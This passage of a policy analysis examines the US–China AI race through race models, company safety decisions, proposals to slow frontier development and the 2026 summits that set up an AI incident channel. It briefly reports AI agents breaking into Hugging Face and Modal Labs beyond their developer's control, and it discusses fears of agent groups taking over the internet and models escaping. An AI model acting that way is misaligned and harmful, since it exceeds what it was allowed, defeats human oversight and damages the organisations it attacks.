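The formula therefore supports both the claim that a lead increases safety and the claim that racing raises the danger. The winner is safer with a longer lead or a less hostile follower. But if the leader doubles its lead from 0.3 to 0.6 and frightens the follower so much that *e* rises from 0.5 to 1, safety stays at 0.6.

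The model also compares teams rather than countries, so the lead that matters is the winner's lead over the next team of any nationality. If an American rival with a capability of 0.85 joins the example with *e* = 1, the leader's safety falls from 0.3 to 0.05, although America is as far ahead of China as before. In December 2026 the companies closest to the front were all American. They presumably mind losing to each other less than losing to China, which would reduce the pressure to cut safety, but Armstrong and colleagues give every pair of teams the same enmity.

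Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. With μ and *e* at 1 and all capabilities public, going from two teams to five raises it from 67 to 83 percent. These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure μ or *e* for real companies.

### What the race model leaves out

The model assigns capability by luck, so teams can't pull ahead by working harder, buying chips or persuading a government to deny chips to a rival. Although the model shows that having a lead is useful, it therefore doesn't show that racing to get one is safe.

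In the model, safety also does nothing except slow a team down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion in which Armstrong took part, pointed out that teams may need some kinds of safety to make their AI work at all. Competition can encourage reliability, because a company whose coding agent deletes customers' files will lose those customers. But it gives companies less reason to prevent a rare catastrophe that customers don't foresee.

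*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which careless teams work faster, precautions reduce careful teams' returns, and the more successful behaviour spreads. Suppose carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast and the reduction from precautions is tiny compared with the prize. If carelessness carries less than a 33 percent risk of ruin, the group as a whole does better when teams are careless. Above about 78 percent, careful behaviour spreads. Between those figures, careless behaviour spreads although everyone would do better if all the teams were careful. In this version a disaster ruins only the careless team, so the model understates the danger if a loss of control would harm the whole world.

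Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, but the teams in their model choose only once. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes, two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance, and a disaster would hurt both. If the risk is low, they keep racing, and if it is high enough, they stop. Here, hiding capabilities makes it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace, probably because neither can tell whether the other is complying. This result is more relevant to talks between Washington and Beijing because the two governments would have to maintain any agreement for years.

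*Prizes* distinguishes three reasons a developer may move too fast: rivalry, impatience for its reward, and disregard for the harm a disaster would do to others. A company with no competitor could therefore still rush, so ending the race would remove only part of the danger.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) proposes that companies promise in advance to share any enormous profits from AI. Losing the race would then hurt less, so teams would have less reason to cut corners on safety. The possible gain is large. In the two-team example with *e* = 1 and public capabilities, each team wins half the time and the AI is safe a third of the time, so each team's expected payoff is one-sixth. If both teams were completely safe, it would be one-half.

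People behave somewhat as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Their opponents' behaviour, the course of the early rounds and the fear of falling behind all pushed them towards unsafe choices, so risk tolerance alone could not explain the results. The volunteers had far less at stake than a head of state would, but the finding suggests that the country in second place may be more dangerous than the leader.

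Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, apply a similar point to governments. They argue that racing is against a country's own interest because it makes a catastrophe more likely, it encourages the opponent to race too, and people may overestimate the prize. They reject the view that countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If they are right, a government deciding how fast to move has to consider how its rival will respond. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that officials who find second place unacceptable might tolerate a 10 percent or greater risk of losing control.

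### Which rivals made companies hurry

OpenAI's history offers a rough test of both claims. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, when no competitor had anything as good, and spent about six months making it safer before releasing it. By May 2024, Google and Anthropic had comparable models. OpenAI released GPT-4o that month, the day before Google's annual developer conference, and The Washington Post later reported that staff had squeezed the new safety tests into about a week. GPT-4o was a smaller advance than GPT-4 and may have needed less testing, but the change is consistent with both claims.

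Companies have sometimes said that competition affects their decisions. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, Altman welcomed the new competitor and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. That April, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that such one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

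Only Altman's announcement named a Chinese company. OpenAI's policy and Kaplan's explanation covered competitors in any country, and the closest competitors were American. These are a few public cases, and companies have good reasons not to say publicly why they shortened a test.

Insiders also describe a contest among American companies. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Media scholar Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a handful of American firms are competing for market share and investors' money, and that Anthropic is winning.

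Chris Hyams, who used to run the jobs website Indeed, calls the claim that America must race China "a self-serving con". His guest essay for Fortune, *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026), appeared two days before the Washington summit. He blames accelerationism, the belief that faster technological development is good in itself, and quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that any slowing of AI "will cost lives". According to Hyams, that argument became unpopular as the public grew more worried about AI, so accelerationists began to talk about China instead.

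Hyams's best evidence of bad faith is that the Trump administration warns about China while allowing Nvidia to sell it advanced chips. The charge doesn't fit Amodei, who has consistently opposed such sales. Hyams also says that China is "not close to catching up", because Chinese companies own only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. That is good reason to doubt that China could race far ahead during a short American delay, but China's best models were only months behind America's.

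Hyams is less persuasive about the Cold War. He says that after the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949, America responded with the greatest global collaboration in history. But President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb within five months of learning of the Soviet test, and both arsenals then grew for decades. Hyams also has a stake in the debate, because he sits on the board of a political group that supports rules for AI.

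### The companies ask for help to slow down

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed the attack on Hugging Face and said its agents had also broken into another company, Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its own model training. He later said on a podcast that AI companies might have to pace development so that society could prepare for the new abilities.

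A week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Amodei signed the letter. The total had passed 1,200 by the next day, when Fortune published Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

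The letter asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI supported it in a statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it. A company can say that without giving up anything now. Still, the letter is good evidence for the racing claim, because employees in the race said their companies might be unable to slow down without outside help.

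On 12 September, Amodei called for an actual slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI's growing ability to build its own successors had made progress much faster since about that summer. Second, the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of disobedient agents could do, and he feared that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

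Amodei's plan has three steps:

- AI companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei says some of this coordination raises legal problems and needs government support.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check compliance.

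The step on coordination among companies addresses the race model's problem of rivalry between American companies. If they agree on a pace, none has to cut back on safety to stay ahead of another, and they can use the country's whole lead over China for testing.

*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had publicly agreed with Amodei by that night. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had not, and Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes him saying, "Run as fast as you can." Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies in the race, so it could lose a lot of business if they slowed down.

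Anthropic, the front-runner, proposed the slowdown, which fits the claim that a lead buys safety. It also fits critics' suspicion of a commercial motive, since a limit on everyone's speed would help keep Anthropic in front. Karpf doubts that Amodei is the right person to set the pace and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators partly addresses these objections, because the evaluators could catch Anthropic breaking its own promises.

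### What Amodei says about China

Amodei has opposed chip sales to China since at least January 2025, when he wrote his guest essay with Pottinger. After R1 came out that month, he wrote that DeepSeek's releases made export controls "even more existentially important", which ChinaTalk quoted in its interview with him. He also suggested, as Thiessen later did, that a temporary lead might become permanent. A year later he still called the next few years critical and saw "no reason to give a giant boost" to China's AI industry during them, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

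By September 2026 he had changed his mind about what to do with the lead, and wanted American companies to use it up, if necessary, to make AI safer. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes his condition that any slowdown be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If American companies slowed by more than that, he wrote, Chinese projects would pull ahead, run the risks American companies were carefully preventing, and perhaps dominate democracies militarily with weapons such as AI-driven drones.

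Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. This objection is fair, since senior Chinese scholars have written about that danger at length. But Amodei has better grounds for worrying about Chinese companies, because several leading ones publish no safety test results. Shultz also doubts that American companies are preventing these risks carefully, and the Hugging Face attack supports his doubt.

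Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China continues. But like Kahl, he doubts that having the best model brings every other advantage. Drones, for example, also need factories, minerals and trained crews. Like Ferguson, he fears that a large American lead could look "like a closing window" to China and provoke it. In the race model, that would be a rise in *e*.

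Amodei's own numbers are the biggest difficulty for his plan. He thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk, but most estimates put China only four to nine months behind. If the lead is eight months, and American companies drop to half speed while Chinese companies keep going at the old American pace, China catches up after 16 months. America makes eight months' worth of progress in that time, so it gains eight extra months for safety research. Slowing down more gently would spread those months over a longer period but not add to them.

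Hyams sees a possible way out because an American slowdown would also slow the Chinese companies that distil American models. If half of China's progress depended on American models, halving American speed would cut China's by a quarter. China would then need 32 months to catch up, and America would gain 16 extra months, which is within Amodei's range. Blocking distillation, as Amodei wants, could gain even more time. But nobody knows how much of China's progress really depends on American models, and Chinese companies would look for other ways to improve.

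Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the lead is much too short in any case. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, which would require China to slow down too. He wants America to pause as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing.

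Amodei rejects that order. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A week later he wrote that America should pause only as part of a global pause that included China. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he put the chances of China joining at "very low" but added that "we should try".

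The choice between Amodei's position and Lifland's depends mostly on how long safety research will take. If a year is enough, a lead of eight months plus some delay on China's side might nearly cover it. If it takes five years, no plausible American lead is long enough to substitute for an agreement with China.

In the November essay Amodei also proposed a legal speed limit, under which a company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh reports that Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days for the law, while Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's rule doesn't bind OpenAI and Google, as a law would, so the shorter wait probably reflects how much time the company thinks it can give up to its American competitors.

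## Can Washington and Beijing agree on anything, and check it?

The joint slowdown that Amodei and Lifland discuss would need an agreement between two governments that have talked about AI only on and off since 2023. By late November 2026 they had agreed on a principle about nuclear weapons, a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but had set no limit on what either country's companies may build. After several meetings, one government announced an understanding that the other did not confirm.

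| Meeting | What both governments confirmed | What only one announced |
|---|---|---|
| California, November 2023 | They would hold official talks on AI | – |
| Geneva, May 2024 | They held the talks | Washington raised China's misuse of AI, and Beijing protested against American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | – |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Official talks on AI would begin again | Trump: the leaders had discussed "standard guardrails" |
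| Washington, September 2026 | A regular AI dialogue, a channel for AI incidents, and work on crisis communication between the two armed forces | The White House: both countries would call AI "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The leaders had discussed AI | Trump: they had agreed on minimum guardrails. Bessent: they had agreed that humans should take part in military decisions |

### California, Geneva and Lima

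When Biden and Xi met in California, their governments announced a channel for consulting each other about AI, according to Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*. They then took six months to arrange the first session, in Geneva. Afterward, each government publicly described the complaints it had raised, and neither gave a date for another session. In July 2024 Beijing suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because Washington was selling weapons to Taiwan. The same dispute could have stopped a second round of AI talks.

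Both governments published the Lima commitment in nearly the same words, so neither can easily deny having made it. But neither can check that the other is keeping it, because that would mean examining the other's nuclear command systems.

Biden left office two months after Lima, and no second session took place. OpenAI had released GPT-4o the day before the Geneva talks. By the time officials next met to discuss AI, 28 months later, Anthropic had built Mythos and Moonshot had published Kimi K3. Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had let more than two years pass between talks.

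### Beijing and New York

Trump told reporters after the Beijing summit of May 2026 that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". Gizmodo's *Trump Says He Discussed ‘Standard’ AI Safety Guardrails With Xi* objected that there is no such standard, since American AI law is a patchwork of state rules. The Next Web reported that the summit did not produce the signed text on AI that observers had hoped for. Xiao describes a more useful result, an agreement between the two leaders to start an official dialogue. Even so, the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

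The dialogue took four months to begin. In the Reuters report *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, Chen (2026) expected the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (PBS News, 2026) reported that each country still saw the other as the obstacle to AI safety a week before the Washington summit.

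In the end AI shared the agenda with trade. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and trade representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, and that he presented this as a means of communication rather than a treaty.

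For several days the alert system was only an American proposal. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up, but Chinese officials did not say whether they accepted the proposal. American officials had also planned to ask AI companies in both countries to share information about threats, according to a Japanese newspaper report that Stanciuc cites. That idea does not appear in the official results of the summit that followed.

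### Washington

The White House released its list of results late on 25 September, and Beijing published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the AI passages from both, which are nearly identical. Each government announced a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, where AI is seventh, between joint drug investigations and two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo.

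The two governments disagree about what to call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides would now call it "super intelligence", or SI. Beijing went on calling it AI. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind because he dislikes the word "artificial", so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not a negotiation about machines that far exceed human ability. The name alone could make readers think the two governments had made much more progress than they had.

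Both governments also promised that the "next" exchange would come by or in November, which implies they counted the New York talks as the first. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, found no major breakthroughs at the summit. But it quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thought regular contact between officials could make relations more durable than friendship between two leaders would.

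### Shenzhen

Bessent set out his hopes for the third summit in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), another Reuters report. *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), published by ifeng, the site of the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix, reports that China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called at the same event for wider cooperation on trade, science and culture, but it attributes plans for the AI talks only to Bessent.

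Trump and Xi met on 19 November. That day Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Without a definition, the agreement commits neither country to anything. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and its article converts dollars into yen, so it may be a translation from Japanese and the quotation may not be Trump's exact words.

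Bessent was more specific the next day in a CNBC interview, which Reuters reported and AsiaOne carried. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in any military decision AI makes, and he added that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions".

Those are very different commitments. Suppose a general orders an attack on a fleet and sends 500 drones that each choose their own target. A human made the major decision and software made 500 smaller ones, so the attack would satisfy the narrower rule but break the broader one. The narrower rule probably requires little of either government, since neither was likely to let software start a war.

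China's state news agency reported no military commitment of either kind. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi asks for closer coordination against AI's security risks and says that AI must always remain under human control. In the same report, Trump names super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's, so Beijing may well agree with him, but a general wish for human control is not a binding military commitment. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work. Neither government seems to have published an account of the November session of the dialogue.

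The presidents expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What stayed outside

Greer said in September that American controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks, though Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen them. Washington tightened the controls three days before the Shenzhen summit, but Ng reported that Trump and Xi still held hands and briefly hugged there. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new restrictions to test the improvement in relations.

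Both governments restricted each other's access to technology all year. Researchers at Fudan University noted that around the time of the May summit, a congressional committee advanced a bill to align allies' controls on chipmaking equipment with Washington's. In late April, Beijing had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026).

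Binding limits were left out because Trump refused them. Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026) reports that on the day he received Xi in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him claiming that this was "China's position also". But Xi said publicly that day that both countries had a responsibility to manage AI and keep it under human control, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

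Four days after announcing the dialogue, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. He made the race-to-win argument, saying that the United States was ahead of China and every other country and "I want to keep it that way", according to a Reuters report that KSL published as *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, also opposed a moratorium and heavy regulation because "we'll lose the race to China". In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, however, 55 percent of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development.

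In Shenzhen, Trump again warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's position sounds more cooperative, but he risked little by taking it, because Trump's refusal meant that neither country would face limits. Nobody has yet found out whether Beijing would accept a binding limit on Chinese companies.

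Neither government's published results include inspections. There is no limit on training or computing power for inspectors to enforce, so the methods for counting chips and watching data centres remain unused.

### Who would have to report an incident

The incident channel is the most concrete result of the three summits in 2026, but the two governments have agreed only to create it. Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

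A government can share information only about accidents it knows of, and most AI accidents begin inside a company. Under an order Trump signed in June, American developers may voluntarily submit powerful models for review before release, but these reviews inform officials about new products, not accidents. California's 2025 AI safety law gives large developers up to 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Chinese rules give most network operators four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident. Without a faster federal rule, Washington could learn of an American accident from Beijing.

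Who staffs the channel also matters. The senior officials who met in New York were finance and trade negotiators, who are used to trading concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander want regular contact between technical experts in the agencies that would handle an incident. They say the exchange should not be a negotiation, because an expert who expects something in return for each piece of information will hold some of it back.

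### What would count as an incident

logogram, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations published on Substack, would limit the channel to dangers that both countries share. These include malfunctions, loss of control, theft by outsiders, misuse by groups that are not governments, and accidents that spill across borders. Governments would handle attacks by each other's spies or armed forces elsewhere.

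The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would qualify under logogram's list because OpenAI had lost control of its agents. But under Bessent's wording, American officials could have decided that a break-in at one software company was not a national security event and told Beijing nothing. Chinese officials would still have wanted to know, because agents that could break into Hugging Face could also have reached companies in China.

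Excluding attacks by governments makes sense, since neither side will report its own spies. But the victim of an attack often can't tell at first who is behind it. If Chinese investigators found unknown AI agents in a bank's network, they might need weeks to rule out American intelligence, and by then a warning would be much less useful. The governments would do better to report such cases at once and move them to another channel if they turn out to be deliberate.

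### What would happen after a false report

A lower threshold for alerts produces more false alarms. Suppose one country's companies see 1,000 strange events a year, ten of them serious. A sensitive test that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 990 would produce about 29 alerts, 20 of them false. A stricter test that catches six and wrongly flags 0.2 percent of the other 990 would produce about eight alerts, two of them false, but would miss four serious incidents.

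The right threshold for an alert depends on what the other side is asked to do. A false alarm does little harm if a bank only has to search its records for a suspicious program, but it could cost a lot of money if the bank has to disconnect its payment system. Two levels of alert would allow for both, as long as the sender also stated its confidence in the report and promised to correct it within a set time.

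Neither government should penalize the other for a false alarm raised in good faith. If Washington warned Beijing that a model had escaped, then found that it had never left the laboratory, and Beijing responded with a public accusation, American officials would wait for certainty the next time and probably warn too late.

Deliberate lies are a harder problem. A government could invent an incident to make its rival shut down a useful system, or describe a planned attack as an accident. The recipient has some protection if each alert must include technical evidence, such as the addresses of the attacking computers or a sample of the harmful code. Chinese engineers could look for that code on their own networks without trusting the Americans who sent it.

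A failure to report an incident is much harder to detect than a false alarm. If a Chinese company lost control of a model and quietly repaired the damage, the United States might never know that Beijing had failed to report it. The best check would be to compare the alerts with incidents that companies, journalists or victims later make public. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack itself, so Beijing could have checked whether Washington had warned it beforehand. China has less independent journalism, so this check would be less useful to American officials.

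The channel also needs regular use. Godek and Elmgren conclude from earlier U.S.–China military talks that such contacts last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some benefit. logogram similarly recommends frequent exchanges when there is no emergency. Operators on the Washington–Moscow hotline sent each other test messages every hour, so they knew the line worked and somebody was there.

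Disputes over other issues could still interrupt the channel. The trade truce was due to expire in January 2027, and Beijing has broken off talks over unrelated disagreements before. Officials could reduce that risk by agreeing in writing to keep the channel open during a dispute, when they are most likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

### How the predictions fared

The outcome was closest to what advocates of narrow deals had recommended, which was an incident channel, exchanges on testing and separate treatment of chips. The two governments agreed on the channel, Bessent said he expected the exchanges, and Washington kept chip controls off the agenda. Thorbecke's wish to keep AI apart from trade bargaining came only partly true, because the same officials handled both.

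Most of these were recommendations, not forecasts, and many appeared after Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning talks. A writer who proposed an incident channel in September was describing an idea already under discussion. The former American officials in Kimmel's survey did make a forecast, and it was more pessimistic. They expected productive talks on only two subjects, nuclear risk and repairing open-source software, and neither is among the announced results on AI for 2026. Their doubts still stand, because the two governments have announced what they will discuss but nothing that the talks have achieved.

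Writers who want America to win the race feared that Beijing would use safety talks to catch up. Washington has made no public concessions. It accepted no limits on its companies and made it harder for China to rent American chips. Outsiders can't test McGuire's fear that China would learn something useful, because the contents of the sessions are secret. Brands called the Shenzhen summit "ridiculous," which is harsh but understandable, since nobody defined the guardrails and only one government announced the military understanding.

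Friedman was right that shared danger could bring the two governments back to talks, if that is why they returned. Both had been worried about Mythos and attacks by small groups. But they have not adopted any of the mechanisms he proposed in 2025 or brought their leading companies into the joint effort he called for in May 2026. It is too early to judge his forecast that both countries will grasp the scale of AI in 2027.

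According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators predicted in July that Washington would tighten its controls on Chinese AI even as it prepared for talks. It did so in November, making this one of the more accurate predictions. Their explanation for the talks was weaker. They said Trump wanted them because he feared China was pulling ahead, but American models had a larger lead in December than in the summer.

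The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, predicted two weeks before the Washington summit that the meeting would bring few major announcements and few substantive new topics. It was mostly right about the announcements, but the incident channel was new. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University gave the most plausible reason for the modest results when she told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it very difficult for them to take strong action together.

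There is no evidence that any column led to these agreements. Friedman's May column came out a week before Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue, but the timing alone doesn't show that he influenced them, since officials had the same news about Mythos. His September column appeared three days after Bessent proposed the alert system in New York.

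## How the US–China lens changed the risks and remedies

Columnists may not have influenced either president, but they did tell readers which dangers to fear and who could address them. Those who treat AI as a matter between Washington and Beijing tend to notice dangers that one country poses to the other, and to prefer remedies that governments can carry out. How far this changed the debate depends partly on what the columns contain and partly on how readers respond.

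### Twelve pieces compared

The table below compares twelve pieces chosen from all the camps. They are not a representative sample, and a different selection would produce different counts. Several writers name more than one danger, so identifying the leading one also required judgement.

Patrick Dugan, an independent AI researcher, wrote the guest essay *Trump Can Totally Reshape AI Race During China Visit. Here’s How* for the Daily Caller News Foundation around the time of the May 2026 summit. Dugan thinks China's leaders do not want superintelligence but fear they will need it to compete. He proposes a treaty that would cover exports from Taiwan, a joint task force against "rogue AI swarms and cyberterror", and a safety pledge for research on self-improving AI.

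In October 2026 Eric Schmidt, Niall Ferguson and Lisa Klaassen, a doctoral candidate at Oxford, published a guest essay in *Foreign Affairs*. According to Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), which carries a Chinese translation, they describe two AI "empires" that other countries will come to depend on. They argue that a great power can afford only two of three things: a lead in technology, global military commitments and generous welfare at home.

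| Date | Piece | Leading danger | Who causes it | Remedy | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Karp, guest essay | Stronger military AI in hostile hands | Unnamed rival states | More software for defence | American engineers and the government |
| October 2023 | Kissinger and Allison, guest essay | AI development without limits | Companies and both powers | Talks between leaders, scientific advisers, later an international agency | Biden and Xi |
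| July 2024 | Altman, guest essay | An authoritarian lead in AI | Authoritarian governments | Secure data centres, more power plants, clear export rules | Washington and AI companies |
| January 2025 | Amodei and Pottinger, guest essay | A Chinese lead in very powerful AI | China | Stricter export controls | The incoming Trump administration |
| 2025 | Fu, guest essay | Technology that advances while relations get worse | American restrictions | Joint work on safety | Both governments |
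| September 2025 | Friedman, column | A superintelligent machine with its own purposes | AI makers in both countries | A trust adjudicator in every AI system | Both governments |
| May 2026 | Friedman, column | Attacks on power and water supplies | Terrorists, criminals and small states | Control over who gets the newest models | Both governments and seven companies |
| May 2026 | Dugan, guest essay for the Daily Caller News Foundation | Rogue AI and cyberterrorism | AI systems and people who misuse them | A treaty | Trump and Xi |
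| July 2026 | The New York Times, editorial | Chinese hackers with a model like Mythos | China | Stricter chip controls | The Trump administration |
| August 2026 | Yuyuan Tantian, state-media post | AI rules that American companies help to write | American companies and Washington | Audits of those companies | Washington |
| September 2026 | Thorbecke, column | Recklessness that each side excuses by suspecting the other | Both governments | Talks about what each side fears | Both governments |
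| October 2026 | Schmidt, Ferguson and Klaassen, guest essay on Huxiu | Decline or war as two AI empires compete | Both powers | Limits on dangerous models and their release | Both governments |

### Enemies and machines

In seven of the twelve pieces, the leading danger comes from a foreign country or an outside group. The two Chinese pieces also fit this pattern, with the United States as the foreign country. Only Friedman, in September 2025, and Dugan treat machines that act on their own as the main danger.

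A danger is easier to write about when it involves an enemy. The New York Times's editorial board could list real Chinese break-ins, name the hackers and ask the president for a specific decision on chips. A columnist who feared losing control of AI in 2024 could cite laboratory experiments and forecasts, but the only people to accuse were the companies trying to prevent it.

Friedman's shift from describing AI as a new species to warning about what two men in a cave could do with it fits this pattern, though he may simply have been following the news about Mythos. Foreign-affairs columnists also tend to write about states and terrorists whatever the subject, and many would never have written about loss of control even without the US–China lens.

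There are also exceptions. Dugan wrote about rogue AI for a conservative outlet, whose readers more often encounter arguments for winning the AI race. Xue Lan in Beijing ranks loss of control above every other risk. In September 2026, Amodei warned about both a Chinese lead and machines that escape control.

Bauschard thinks Amodei's two warnings contradict each other. For a lead in AI to bring military domination, AI would have to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and trained engineers. If it became that powerful, he asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control it. This is a serious problem for writers who mention only the Chinese lead, because the more decisive they say AI will be, the more they need to explain how the winner would control it. Amodei at least has an answer, which is to use the lead to gain time for safety research.

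### What happened to rules for companies

All twelve pieces call for governments to act. Five clearly propose rules for AI companies: Friedman's two columns, Dugan's call for a treaty, Yuyuan Tantian's call for audits, and Schmidt, Ferguson and Klaassen's call for release limits. In all five, the rules are part of a bargain with the other country. An American reader could conclude that nothing can be done about American companies until China agrees.

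John Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, published by the British site UnHerd the day before the Washington summit, pointed out that a request to slow down might look odd from Beijing. He imagined Xi replying that if Trump was worried about American AI spinning out of control, he should do something about it. Trump would not need Xi's agreement to act, since Washington can already test American models without it.

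Surprisingly, the proposals for domestic measures that didn't depend on China's actions came from writers who wanted the United States to win the AI race. Karp wanted barriers between AI programs and the power grid. Amodei and Pottinger wanted the government to assess how AI systems might threaten national security. Neither proposal was the main point of its essay, but work on both could have started immediately.

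In American politics, talk of an AI race has often come with fewer rules. Arbel and Tokson recount in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that in 2025 Trump rescinded Biden's executive order, which had required basic safety reports from AI companies, and a few days later told officials to change policies that might inhibit AI development. Six months after that, the White House published a plan for winning the race that called for removing barriers to innovation. Axios columnists wrote the same year that the contest with China explained why the federal government had "scant interest in regulating AI" and why both parties were silent about the threat to jobs.

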